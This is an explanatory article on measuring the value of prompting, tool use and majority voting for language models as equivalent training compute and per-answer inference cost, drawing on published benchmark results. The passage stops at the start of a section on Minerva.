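# Prompting, tool and sampling gains measured in training compute and inference cost

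## How a gain is converted into training compute

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it once on a very large body of writing. Training sets the model's parameters, which are numbers that normally stay fixed while people use it. For years the most dependable way to get a better model was to train a bigger one on more text, but this has become so expensive that only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs.

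A trained model often scores higher when its user rewords the question, gives it a calculator or a search engine, runs it inside an agent program (code that lets a model act in steps, keep notes and retry), or asks it the same question forty times and keeps the most common answer. Researchers call these techniques post-training enhancements, and use "elicitation" more generally for getting more out of an existing model. Some enhancements need a short period of further training, called fine-tuning, but none repeats the original training run.

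These techniques are hard to compare because each one helps on different tests. A ten-point gain in school mathematics is not equivalent to a ten-point gain in factual recall, and a forecaster can't use either number to compare the technique with training a larger model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount.

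### Counting compute

Compute here means the amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total a developer uses once to produce the model, while inference compute is what the model's operator uses each time someone runs it.

Two rules of thumb are enough to estimate compute in most cases. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a model with N parameters performs about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP), a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training takes about three times as many operations per token because it adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. *Compute-Constrained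 Data Selection* (2024) checked this estimate against a component-by-component count and found little difference. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The compute for a single answer, in FLOP, is calculated as 2 × N × (tokens read + tokens written), where N is the model's number of parameters. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) adds the tokens of the question to those of the generated reasoning, and *Scale or Reason?* (2025) likewise adds the compute for the prompt to that of one pass for every token generated. GPT-3 uses 1.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to read a 200-token question and write a 300-token answer, about one part in 1.8 billion of its training compute. A prompt that makes the model write 3,000 tokens instead of 300 multiplies the compute for that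 answer by 6.4.

The rules need two corrections for newer models. First, many now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's parts, so N should count only the parameters used in the computation, as *NITP* (2026) does. Second, the 2N rule omits the work of comparing each new token with all the earlier ones, which matters for long texts. For a model of GPT-3's shape, this work adds about 1% to the 2N estimate at 2,000 tokens of context, and at roughly 150,000 tokens it would equal the estimate.

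### Why scores follow the logarithm of compute

Researchers measure compute in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) because a model's improvement depends on the ratio by which its training compute increases. An extra 10²³ FLOP would greatly improve a model trained with 10²² FLOP but make almost no difference to one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

The pattern is clearest in the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained a range of small models and found that the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.093), where C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of what is left of that part.

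A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and its score has a floor and a ceiling. Small models do little better than guessing. As compute grows, models answer more questions correctly, until only the hardest or faulty ones remain. The scores form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) fits such a curve to benchmark errors. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds the same shape for compute spent on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a program or a person grades the results.

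When benchmark scores follow an S-curve against log training compute, a gain of a fixed number of points per tenfold increase in compute is a meaningful measure only in the steep middle, where the curve is nearly straight. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* plots capability as a straight line against log compute, but includes a note that the straight line doesn't make much sense for benchmark scores.

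Real models also don't follow the curve exactly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a 2026 paper, compares models before and after post-training. The best post-trained scores rise steadily with pretraining compute, but the scores of raw models often break that pattern across model families. This complicates estimates of the compute-equivalent gain, which depend on the curve for models without the enhancement, often the less regular of the two.

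### The definition

Davidson and colleagues define the gain in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, dividing the compute between model size and data as efficiently as possible, and measure its score, p.
2. Apply the enhancement to a model trained with the same C and measure the new score, p∗.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute with which a model without the enhancement would score p∗.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

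The unenhanced models whose scores supply C′ are the baseline.

In an invented example, a developer has a family of plain models that gain 15 points on a science test with each tenfold increase in training compute. The model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 40%, or 52% with a new prompt. To gain those 12 points through training alone, the developer would have to multiply compute by 10^(12/15), or about 6.3. So C′, the training compute a plain model would need to score 52%, is about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the prompt's gain is equivalent to about 6.3 times as much training compute.

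The measured gain from a prompt also depends on how much extra training raises the score. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 10 points, the same improvement from 40% to 52% would count as a gain of 16. If it added 5 points, the gain would be about 250, even though the prompt is no better. Davidson and colleagues list this among the pitfalls of their unit, because a high number may reflect a good enhancement or a benchmark on which more training hardly helps. In the extreme case, no plain model can do the task at any size, and C′ does not exist. This is common with agent programs, since a bare model cannot run code or open a website, and Davidson and colleagues give no number for many of them.

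Two models with the same score on one test can still differ in overall ability. More training compute tends to improve a model broadly, while a calculator improves its arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues point out that an enhancement with a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the training compute.

### Estimating the gain from published results

Researchers rarely train a second model with compute C′ to check whether it matches the enhanced one. Davidson and colleagues instead looked in other people's papers for cases where a smaller model with the enhancement outscores a larger model without it, and where the two models are otherwise as similar as possible. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

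Suppose the developer in the example has plain models trained with 10²³, 5 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, which score 40%, 50.5% and 55%. With the new prompt, the smallest model scores 52%. It beats the middle model, so the gain is equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute. It falls short of the largest, so these comparisons don't reveal the true figure of 6.3. Toolformer is a real example. Its developers fine-tuned a model of 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On several benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which had about twenty times its training compute, so the survey puts its gain on those benchmarks above 20.

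The compute ratio can safely be called a lower bound on the gain only if the larger model used its compute well. If its developers trained it on too little data for its size, a better-planned run could have reached the same score with less compute, and the ratio overstates the gain. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem with PaLM, the Google model family behind several of their figures. Comparing Toolformer with GPT-3 is also difficult because they come from different model families and differ in more than size.

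Where the enhanced model falls just short of the larger plain one, the survey uses the ratio of their training compute as a rough point estimate. The more general method is to fit a curve to the scores of plain models at three or more sizes, find the training compute at which the curve reaches the enhanced model's score, and divide that by the enhanced model's own training compute. This method gave the figure of 6.3.

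Fitted curves can be badly wrong outside the range of the data. For Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific and mathematical text, a straight-line fit on the MATH benchmark gave a gain of 1,700, and 1.2 million when the model also voted among many answers. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these figures implausibly high. The fits also rely on few data points. *Observational Scaling Laws* notes that researchers often fit such curves to three to five models of one family, and some of the survey's estimates use only two, which cannot show whether the relationship is a straight line. In one of these estimates, 200 times the compute had raised the score by 20 points, so an enhancement that added 8 points was assigned a gain of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

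### Extra compute to match, or compute saved

The gain can also be defined as how much less compute an enhanced model would need to match the plain one, rather than how much more a plain model would need to match the enhanced one. Davidson and colleagues used the latter definition but called the former equally valid. The two give the same result only if the enhancement is worth the same factor at every scale.

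Suppose the invented prompt helps large models more than small ones, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points to an enhanced model's score and 15 to a plain model's. At 10²³ FLOP the plain model still scores 40% and the enhanced model 52%, and the plain model still needs 6.3 times as much compute to match the enhanced one. But the enhanced model loses 20 points for each tenfold cut in compute, so dropping 12 points, back to 40%, saves only a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4. On a graph with compute along the bottom, both factors are horizontal distances between the same two lines, the first measured at 52% and the second at 40%.

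Gundlach and colleagues show how much a gain can depend on the scale at which it is measured. They express the compute saved by a better training algorithm as a factor f(C), where the better algorithm needs only C/f(C) compute to match the older one at C. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so the gain from Transformers has no single value that holds at every scale.

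The choice of baseline matters just as much. In the same paper, extrapolated gains for a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models grow by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stay constant at a factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers.

The lines are probably not parallel for post-training enhancements either. Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often benefit more from techniques such as step-by-step prompting. They computed each gain at the scale used in the paper that introduced the technique and declined to extrapolate, so a figure taken from GPT-3 or PaLM does not apply to a 2026 model.

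Gains in training algorithms are now routinely stated as multiples of training compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a combined 3.5-fold gain from three such improvements in a small model. Forecasters multiply actual training compute by gains of this kind to get what they call effective compute. A better optimiser or learning schedule doesn't make the finished model more expensive to run, but a prompting, tool or sampling enhancement may add to the cost of every answer, so its gain means little unless its costs are reported too.

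Estimates of any of these factors from published models may be unreliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less training compute. It found yearly savings ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold and describes the method as quite unreliable.

### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues applied the definition to fourteen techniques or groups of techniques, most of them from 2021 to 2023, and ran no experiments of their own. For each they estimated the gain and two costs: the one-time cost of any fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute, and the per-use cost, as a multiple of the inference compute without the enhancement. The ranges in their summary, by category, are these:

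| Category | What changes | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Per-use cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model learns to call a browser, calculator or text database | >13 to >43 | about 0.01% to 3.3% | 1 to 1.1 times |
| Prompting | The input contains worked examples or asks for reasoning | >9 to >26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Agent programs | Code organises many calls to the model | >10 (one estimate) | none | 80 to 100 times |
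| Answer selection | The system generates many answers and picks one | about 6 to >26 | about 0.001% to 0.45% | 1 to 200 times |
| Data | The model trains further on better examples | about 5 to >3,900 | about 0.04% to 10% | 1, or at least 16 to 64 with voting |

Most gains are equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5 times, and some to more than 20 times. The one-time cost is typically under 1% of the original training cost. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a shorter account of the same study, puts the typical gain between 5 and 30 times and reports that inference usually costs no more than before.

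Every technique in the survey that leaves the inference cost unchanged involves fine-tuning. Every technique that needs no fine-tuning, and for which the survey gives a cost, makes each answer at least several times more expensive. One of the entries listed as "1 time" is an improved verifier (a model that scores candidate answers), and its baseline was already expensive because it generated and scored many answers per question.

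The gains are closer to best cases than to averages. Where a benchmark offered several valid pairs of models, the authors kept the pair with the highest ratio unless they had a specific reason to reject it. This is sound for a single enhanced model, since the largest of several lower bounds is the most informative. But the pairs often involved enhanced models of different sizes, and then the highest ratio reflects the size at which the technique looked best. The summary also leads with the benchmarks where a technique did well. Toolformer has a gain of more than 20, but in translation its gain is 1, meaning no improvement. Text retrieval had a gain of 43 on one collection of documents and almost none on two others.

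Results were also selected before the survey began, because people who introduce a technique choose which benchmarks to report. Davidson and colleagues suspect they are more likely to report a larger plain model's score when their own method beats it. No gain can be calculated without that comparison, so the survey tends to miss cases where the larger model did better. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in individual figures but thought them informative in aggregate. However, averaging many estimates reduces only random error, not a bias they share. This selection would inflate the estimates, while the use of lower bounds would reduce them by an unknown amount. "More than 5" is best read as the gain these techniques achieved on tasks that suited them.

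The estimates are also old. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that nearly all the enhancements in the survey date from 2022 and 2023, and by May 2025 Josephson was calling the estimates potentially dated. Epoch AI, whose staff took part in the study, later listed the study's method as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### Three meanings of "low-compute"

An enhancement can take little compute to discover, install or run, and people who call one "low-compute" do not always mean the same thing.

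The best evidence on how much compute it takes to discover an improvement concerns training methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining two openly released models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. The experiments that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/7,000 of the compute used to train GPT-3. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible amount, and about half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2 in 2019. These estimates exclude failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and Barnett did not study post-training methods.

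Claims about how much compute it takes to develop prompts and agent programs rest mostly on argument. Barnett thinks it may take less than other kinds of development, since post-training has generally used less, but adds that this could change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively lists agent programs among the routes to better AI that might not depend on compute-heavy experiments. Many enhancements work only on models above a certain size, so a researcher can find one with little compute only because someone else has already trained a large model.

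The survey's "under 1%" refers to the compute needed to install an enhancement, as a share of the original training compute. Toolformer's fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 0.1% of the original training compute, and a new prompt takes none. For a large model, though, even 1% can be a lot of compute. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 1% of that is about two-thirds of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The percentage also leaves out human work, such as making the 800,000 labels used to train the improved verifier, which at five seconds each would take more than a thousand hours.

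The rule for inference compute implies that reading or writing more tokens, or generating more answers, takes more operations every time the model is used. A hundredfold increase barely matters to someone who wants to show once that a model can do a dangerous task. For GPT-3 and the 500-token exchange described earlier, it brings the total to 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the training compute. But a company that answers millions of questions a day needs a hundred times as much compute for every one of them.

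## Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its working before it answers, which often lets it solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. This takes no further training, so all the extra compute is used in generating each answer. A Google team, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Davidson and colleagues took their main estimate of its gain from that paper's results.

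### What the prompt does

Users commonly put a few solved examples before a new question so that the model picks up the pattern. In the standard version, each example is a question followed by its answer. Wei and colleagues added the reasoning in between. In one of their examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. Instead of giving only the answer, 11, the chain-of-thought version first works out that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. After eight such examples, a large enough model writes its own reasoning before it answers the next question.

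Later the same year, Kojima and colleagues found that adding only "Let's think step by step" to the prompt also raised scores. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this often helps less than hand-written examples for the task.

A model that writes more tokens also does more arithmetic, but in two experiments this extra inference compute improved results only when the model used it to write intermediate steps before answering. Wei and colleagues prompted LaMDA, another Google model, to write a row of dots before its answer instead of reasoning. On grade-school maths problems it scored 6.4%, against 6.5% with the standard prompt and 14.3% with reasoning. When the reasoning came after the answer, it scored 6.1%. At Anthropic, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced a model's reasoning with dots, up to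 the length of the longest chain it had written for the question, and found no gain on any of eight tests.

### Where the figure of nine comes from

Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM at three sizes. The table shows the percentage of problems each size solved on two of the maths tests they used. GSM8K has grade-school word problems that typically take three or four steps. MAWPS is easier, and many of its problems take only one or two.

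| PaLM parameters | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, with reasoning | MAWPS, answers only | MAWPS, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 61.8 | 80.3 |
| 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 79.2 | 93.3 |

Without chain-of-thought prompting, increasing the model's size from 62 to 540 billion parameters raised its GSM8K score by 8.3 points. Adding reasoning to the examples in the prompt raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score by 20.3 points. Google trained all three model sizes on the same 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their parameter counts. The 6 × N × D rule, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, gives about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP for the 62-billion-parameter model and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for the largest. The ratio is 8.7, which Davidson and colleagues round to 9.

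MAWPS gives the same ratio. On that benchmark, the 62-billion-parameter model with chain-of-thought prompting barely beats the 540-billion-parameter model without it, so 9 is close to a point estimate. On GSM8K the smaller model wins by 12 points, so 9 is a lower bound and the true figure could be any amount higher. A straight line through the GSM8K scores of the two larger models without chain-of-thought prompting would put the gain near 200, but this requires extrapolating far beyond the largest PaLM.

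The survey's summary lists the gain as more than 9 on "many benchmarks", which is generous. Wei and colleagues used five maths tests. On two of the other three, the reasoning prompt lowered the 62-billion-parameter model's score, from 48.2% to 46.7% on SVAMP and from 25.6% to 22.4% on AQuA. On the third, ASDiv, it added 3.2 points, while enlarging the model to 540 billion parameters added 13.4. Outside maths, the survey also reports a gain of about 9 on a test of whether sentences about sports are plausible, and smaller gains on other commonsense tests.

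The highest figure comes from a toy task, in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". With reasoning in the examples, the 8-billion-parameter model got more than 18% of two-word names right. Without it, the 540-billion-parameter model got 7.6% with 67 times the training compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 67-fold. But without reasoning in the examples, models hardly improve at this task as they grow. The three sizes scored 2.6%, 6.8% and 7.6%, and with so little improvement from scale, almost any gain from prompting would equal a huge increase in training compute. As Wei and colleagues acknowledge, the examples also contain the complete method, and the model only has to repeat it with new letters.

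### A second estimate

Davidson and colleagues considered the PaLM figures unreliable enough to make another estimate, using data from Lanham and colleagues, who had studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. To test this, Lanham and colleagues measured the accuracy of models of several sizes on eight multiple-choice tests, with and without reasoning. The models were already tuned as chat assistants, and the researchers prompted them to reason by writing "Let's think step by step" rather than by giving worked examples.

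Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain on each test by fitting a straight line through the plain scores at 52 and 175 billion parameters, plotted against the logarithm of model size. The table shows these estimates beside the accuracies that Lanham and colleagues report for a 175-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Compute-equivalent gain at 52 billion | Accuracy at 175 billion, without and with reasoning (%) |
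|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 2 | 71, 66 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.7 | 82, 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1.5 | 88, 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 1.4 | 96, 96 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.4 | 59, 63 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 1.3 | 42, 43 |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 1.2 | 68, 71 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.05 | 28, 43 |

The gain is between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the tests. The 0.05 for AQuA is meaningless because, without chain-of-thought prompting, the 175-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 52-billion-parameter one. The fitted line slopes downwards, so a higher score corresponds to a smaller model. A gain of 0.05 implies that the prompt left the model no better than one trained with a twentieth of the compute, but reasoning helped the 175-billion-parameter model more on AQuA than on any other test.

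The HellaSwag gain of 2 at 52 billion parameters is the best of the seven results, but it may not hold for larger models. At 175 billion parameters, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the HellaSwag score by about 5 points.

### Why the estimates differ

Davidson and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that Google trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which weakened the plain baseline and so inflated the gain. The 780 billion training tokens amount to about 98 per parameter for the smallest model, 13 for the middle one and 1.4 for the largest.

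A better-trained baseline could overturn the MAWPS result much more easily than the GSM8K result. On MAWPS, the 62-billion-parameter model with reasoning leads the plain 540-billion-parameter model by only 1.1 points. On GSM8K, the plain model would have to score 29.9% instead of 17.9% to close the gap.

The second estimate may also have this problem. Lanham and colleagues give no details of the original training, and Davidson and colleagues expected less undertraining mainly because Lanham's paper came out well after researchers had found better ways to divide compute between model size and training data. Davidson and colleagues also assumed that the 52-billion and 175-billion-parameter models were trained on the same number of tokens. If so, the larger model had less than a third as many tokens per parameter, a milder form of the imbalance in PaLM.

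The other explanation is that the second set of tests contains less mathematics and symbol manipulation. Much of it tests factual recall. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short at different points to see whether the answer changed. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the two ARC tests and OpenBookQA, compared with more than 60% of the time on AQuA.

Wei and colleagues expect chain-of-thought prompting to help most when a task needs several steps, the model is large, and scores without it rise slowly with model size. But when scores rise slowly, matching even a small improvement through scaling takes a lot of training compute. The compute-equivalent gain therefore overstates the benefit most on the tasks best suited to the prompt.

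The survey does not try to separate other differences, such as the tuning of Lanham's models as assistants and the lack of worked examples. Given all these differences, the figure of 9 applies to multi-step arithmetic on one family of 2022 models, and 1.2 to 2 is the better guide for general multiple-choice questions.

### How the gain changes with model size

MAWPS is useful for studying the effect of model size because the plain scores rise steadily. A straight line between neighbouring plain models gives a gain of about 1.3 for the 8-billion-parameter PaLM and about 10 for the 62-billion one. The same comparison is impossible for the 540-billion model because no larger plain PaLM exists. The line that gave a gain of 200 on GSM8K would give the largest model a gain of about 26,000 on that benchmark, which is not credible.

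Small models often did worse with chain-of-thought prompting. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM lost 0.8 points on GSM8K, only about eleven of the 1,319 questions, but the smaller versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 also scored lower. GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, while the 175-billion version rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. Wei and colleagues read the small models' reasoning and found it fluent but illogical. On the sports test, however, the 8-billion PaLM with reasoning scored 75.2%, ahead of the 72.1% scored by the 62-billion PaLM without it.

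The gain does not keep growing with model size, though. In Lanham and colleagues' data, models below 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from reasoning, but the benefit did not noticeably increase between 52 and 175 billion, except on AQuA. A model has to be capable enough to reason usefully, but once it can answer most of the questions directly, reasoning adds little.

### What each answer costs

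Davidson and colleagues estimated the inference compute by comparing the lengths of the worked reasoning and the bare answers in the Google team's prompts. The reasoning was up to ten times as long. Inference compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a direct answer of length 1 from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM takes 540 units, and reasoning ten times as long from the 62-billion-parameter model takes 620. At that length, the smaller model uses slightly more compute per answer, though it took only about a ninth of the compute to train.

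Training the smaller model saves about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a direct answer of five tokens, the extra 80 units come to 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the operator would have to produce nearly three trillion answers before the extra inference used up that saving. The smaller model also solves more of GSM8K (30%, compared with 18% for the plain 540-billion model), so it uses less compute per correct answer even at 620 units.

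Leaving the prompt out of the comparison also favours the large model. The question about Roger has 27 words, the direct answer has 4, and the answer with reasoning has 25 words and symbols. If each counts as one token, the 62-billion model processes 52 tokens using 3,224 units of arithmetic, and the 540-billion model processes 31 using 16,740. The smaller model therefore needs about a fifth of the arithmetic, and adding eight examples of the same length to each prompt leaves the ratio unchanged. For the 62-billion model alone, reasoning multiplies the total arithmetic by about 1.7 in this example, far less than the survey's factor of ten.

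However, counting only operations understates the time spent writing, because a model can read a whole prompt in parallel but has to write its tokens one after another. A user therefore waits mainly for the written part, so the tenfold figure is more relevant to waiting time.

Some of that length may be unnecessary. Wei and colleagues also tried a terser style of reasoning on LaMDA. It lost part of the gain on the harder GSM8K problems, scoring 11.1% against 14.3% with the original examples, but did about as well on the easier MAWPS problems, with 59.6% against 57.9%.

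### Whether the prompt still helps

Developers now train models on large amounts of worked reasoning, and many models write out the steps without being asked. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that this training has lowered the model size at which chain-of-thought prompting starts to work. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested what a chain-of-thought prompt adds for three small models from 2024. Mathstral specialises in mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5 is a general model with improved reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without that focus. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K, and the last column shows each model's best result with worked examples from the GSM8K training set.

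| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked examples, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Even when given only the question, all three models beat the 56.9% that the 540-billion-parameter PaLM reached with a reasoning prompt. Adding the short phrase raises Llama's score by 14 points, because Llama sometimes answers before working through the problem. It adds 2.3 points for the other two, or about thirty questions.

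Chain-of-thought prompting adds little for Mathstral and Qwen because they already reason by default, so their scores with plain prompts include the benefit of reasoning. Their baseline inference compute also includes the extra tokens. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length do even more reasoning by default.

Chain-of-thought prompting originally used worked examples, but these now lower Mathstral's score by almost 10 points compared with giving it the question alone. Pushkin and colleagues think that having to imitate the style and format of someone else's solutions distracts the model. Examples that Mathstral had written itself did much less harm, which fits this explanation. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) likewise found that, for chat-tuned models on GSM8K and competition mathematics, an instruction to reason step by step can work better without examples.

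Developers still often report a model's score with worked examples as its baseline, which can make a newer enhancement look more effective than it is. If a new technique brought Mathstral to 84%, it would appear to add 10 points over that baseline, even though the model already scores 84% when given only the question. This false improvement could look like a large gain when converted into training compute.

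Step-by-step prompting can still help on harder problems. *QuantumBench* (2025), a test of quantum science problems, tried it on ten models without special training for long reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gained the most accuracy, but its much longer answers significantly raised its inference cost.

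## Self-consistency and majority voting

A single chain of reasoning can go wrong at any step. In self-consistency, also called majority voting, a model works through the same question many times, and the most common final answer is used. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022), introduced the method as an addition to chain-of-thought prompting that needs no further training.

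### How the vote works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the program running the model usually takes the most probable token each time (greedy decoding), so the model always writes the same solution. Self-consistency works differently:

1. The program gives the model the question with the usual worked examples.
2. It picks each token at random, favouring the probable ones, so that repeated runs produce different solutions.
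3. It takes the final answer from each solution and discards the reasoning.
4. It submits the most common answer.

One GSM8K problem is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions used different methods, but both count as votes for the right answer, 25. One calculated 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

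With 40 solutions per question, voting raised the GSM8K score of LaMDA (137 billion parameters) from 17.1% to 27.7% and that of the largest PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. Random sampling matters. When Wang, Wei and colleagues instead put the worked examples in 40 different orders and took a majority vote over the greedy answers, LaMDA reached only 19.2%. Weighting solutions by the probability the model assigned them didn't help, because PaLM assigned about the same probability to nearly all its solutions.

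### When voting entrenches an error

Voting works because wrong answers split the vote. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) note in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* that there are many ways to get a question wrong and usually very few ways to get it right.

Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time, and its wrong attempts are spread evenly over six values, 10% each. The program takes a majority vote over three attempts and breaks ties at random. At least two attempts are right 35.2% of the time. Another 36% of the time, one is right and the other two are wrong in different ways, and the right answer wins a third of those ties. The vote is therefore right about 47% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt.

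If every wrong attempt instead gives the same value, perhaps because the question is easy to misread in one particular way, the model is still right 40% of the time on a single attempt, but the vote is right only 35% of the time. With hundreds of attempts, the vote would almost always be right in the first case and almost always wrong in this one.

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) observed the second pattern. On questions where the majority answer was wrong, accuracy fell as they added samples.

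Majority voting can raise a model's average score even when it makes the model less likely to answer most questions correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 samples from two small models on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. The average scores still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points.

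### What voting is worth in training compute

Lifland, Becker and Campos converted the Google results into equivalent increases in training compute in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, which they describe as incomplete and partly guesswork. They compared LaMDA with PaLM, which had about seven times as much training compute. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 39.4 points more than LaMDA without voting, while voting added 10.6 points to LaMDA's score. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, voting helped LaMDA as much as multiplying its training compute by 7^(10.6/39.4), or about 1.7.

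| Benchmark | LaMDA, one answer (%) | LaMDA, vote of 40 (%) | PaLM, one answer (%) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (maths) | 49.0 | 58.2 | 74.0 | 2.0 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 38.9 | 53.3 | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 17.1 | 27.7 | 56.5 | 1.7 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 75.3 | 79.3 | 95.3 | 1.5 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 55.1 | 59.8 | 85.2 | 1.4 |

Lifland, Becker and Campos chose 1.5 as their estimate for an average task. The same calculation for benchmarks they left out gives a wider range, from no gain on a task that involves joining the last letters of four words to about 3 on MultiArith, another set of maths problems.

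Every voting score lies between two measured scores, so these estimates don't require extrapolation. But LaMDA and PaLM differ in more than compute. If better data explains some of PaLM's lead, compute alone raises scores less than the calculation assumes, and voting is equivalent to more training compute than estimated. Google also trained PaLM on too little text for its size. With enough text, PaLM's lead would have been larger and the estimates for voting lower. The one-answer scores already include chain-of-thought prompting, so 1.7 is the gain from adding voting to it.

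Lifland and colleagues don't report the inference compute for voting in their main table. Sampling forty solutions generates forty times as many tokens as sampling one, but the model can process the prompt only once. With a 200-token question and 300-token answers, it processes 12,200 tokens instead of 500, which takes about 24 times the compute. The alternative, a model trained with 1.7 times the compute, would use much less compute per question than voting. If its developer divided the extra training compute evenly between size and data, it would have about 1.3 times as many parameters and use about 1.3 times as much compute per answer.

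Voting can still take less compute overall than extra training if the model answers few enough questions. Training LaMDA took about 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP, so using 1.7 times as much would have added 2.5 × 10²³. If a solution is 100 tokens long, 39 extra solutions take about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per question. The extra inference would exceed the compute saved in training after roughly 230 million questions. Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, which give most of the improvement and would raise that number.

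### Minerva and the danger of extrapolation

The largest conversion in the 2023 survey, for Minerva, also involves voting. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested Minerva, a mathematical version of PaLM, on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of school competition problems. They sampled 256 solutions per question on MATH and 100 on GSM8K for the two smaller models, and 64 and 40 for the largest. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

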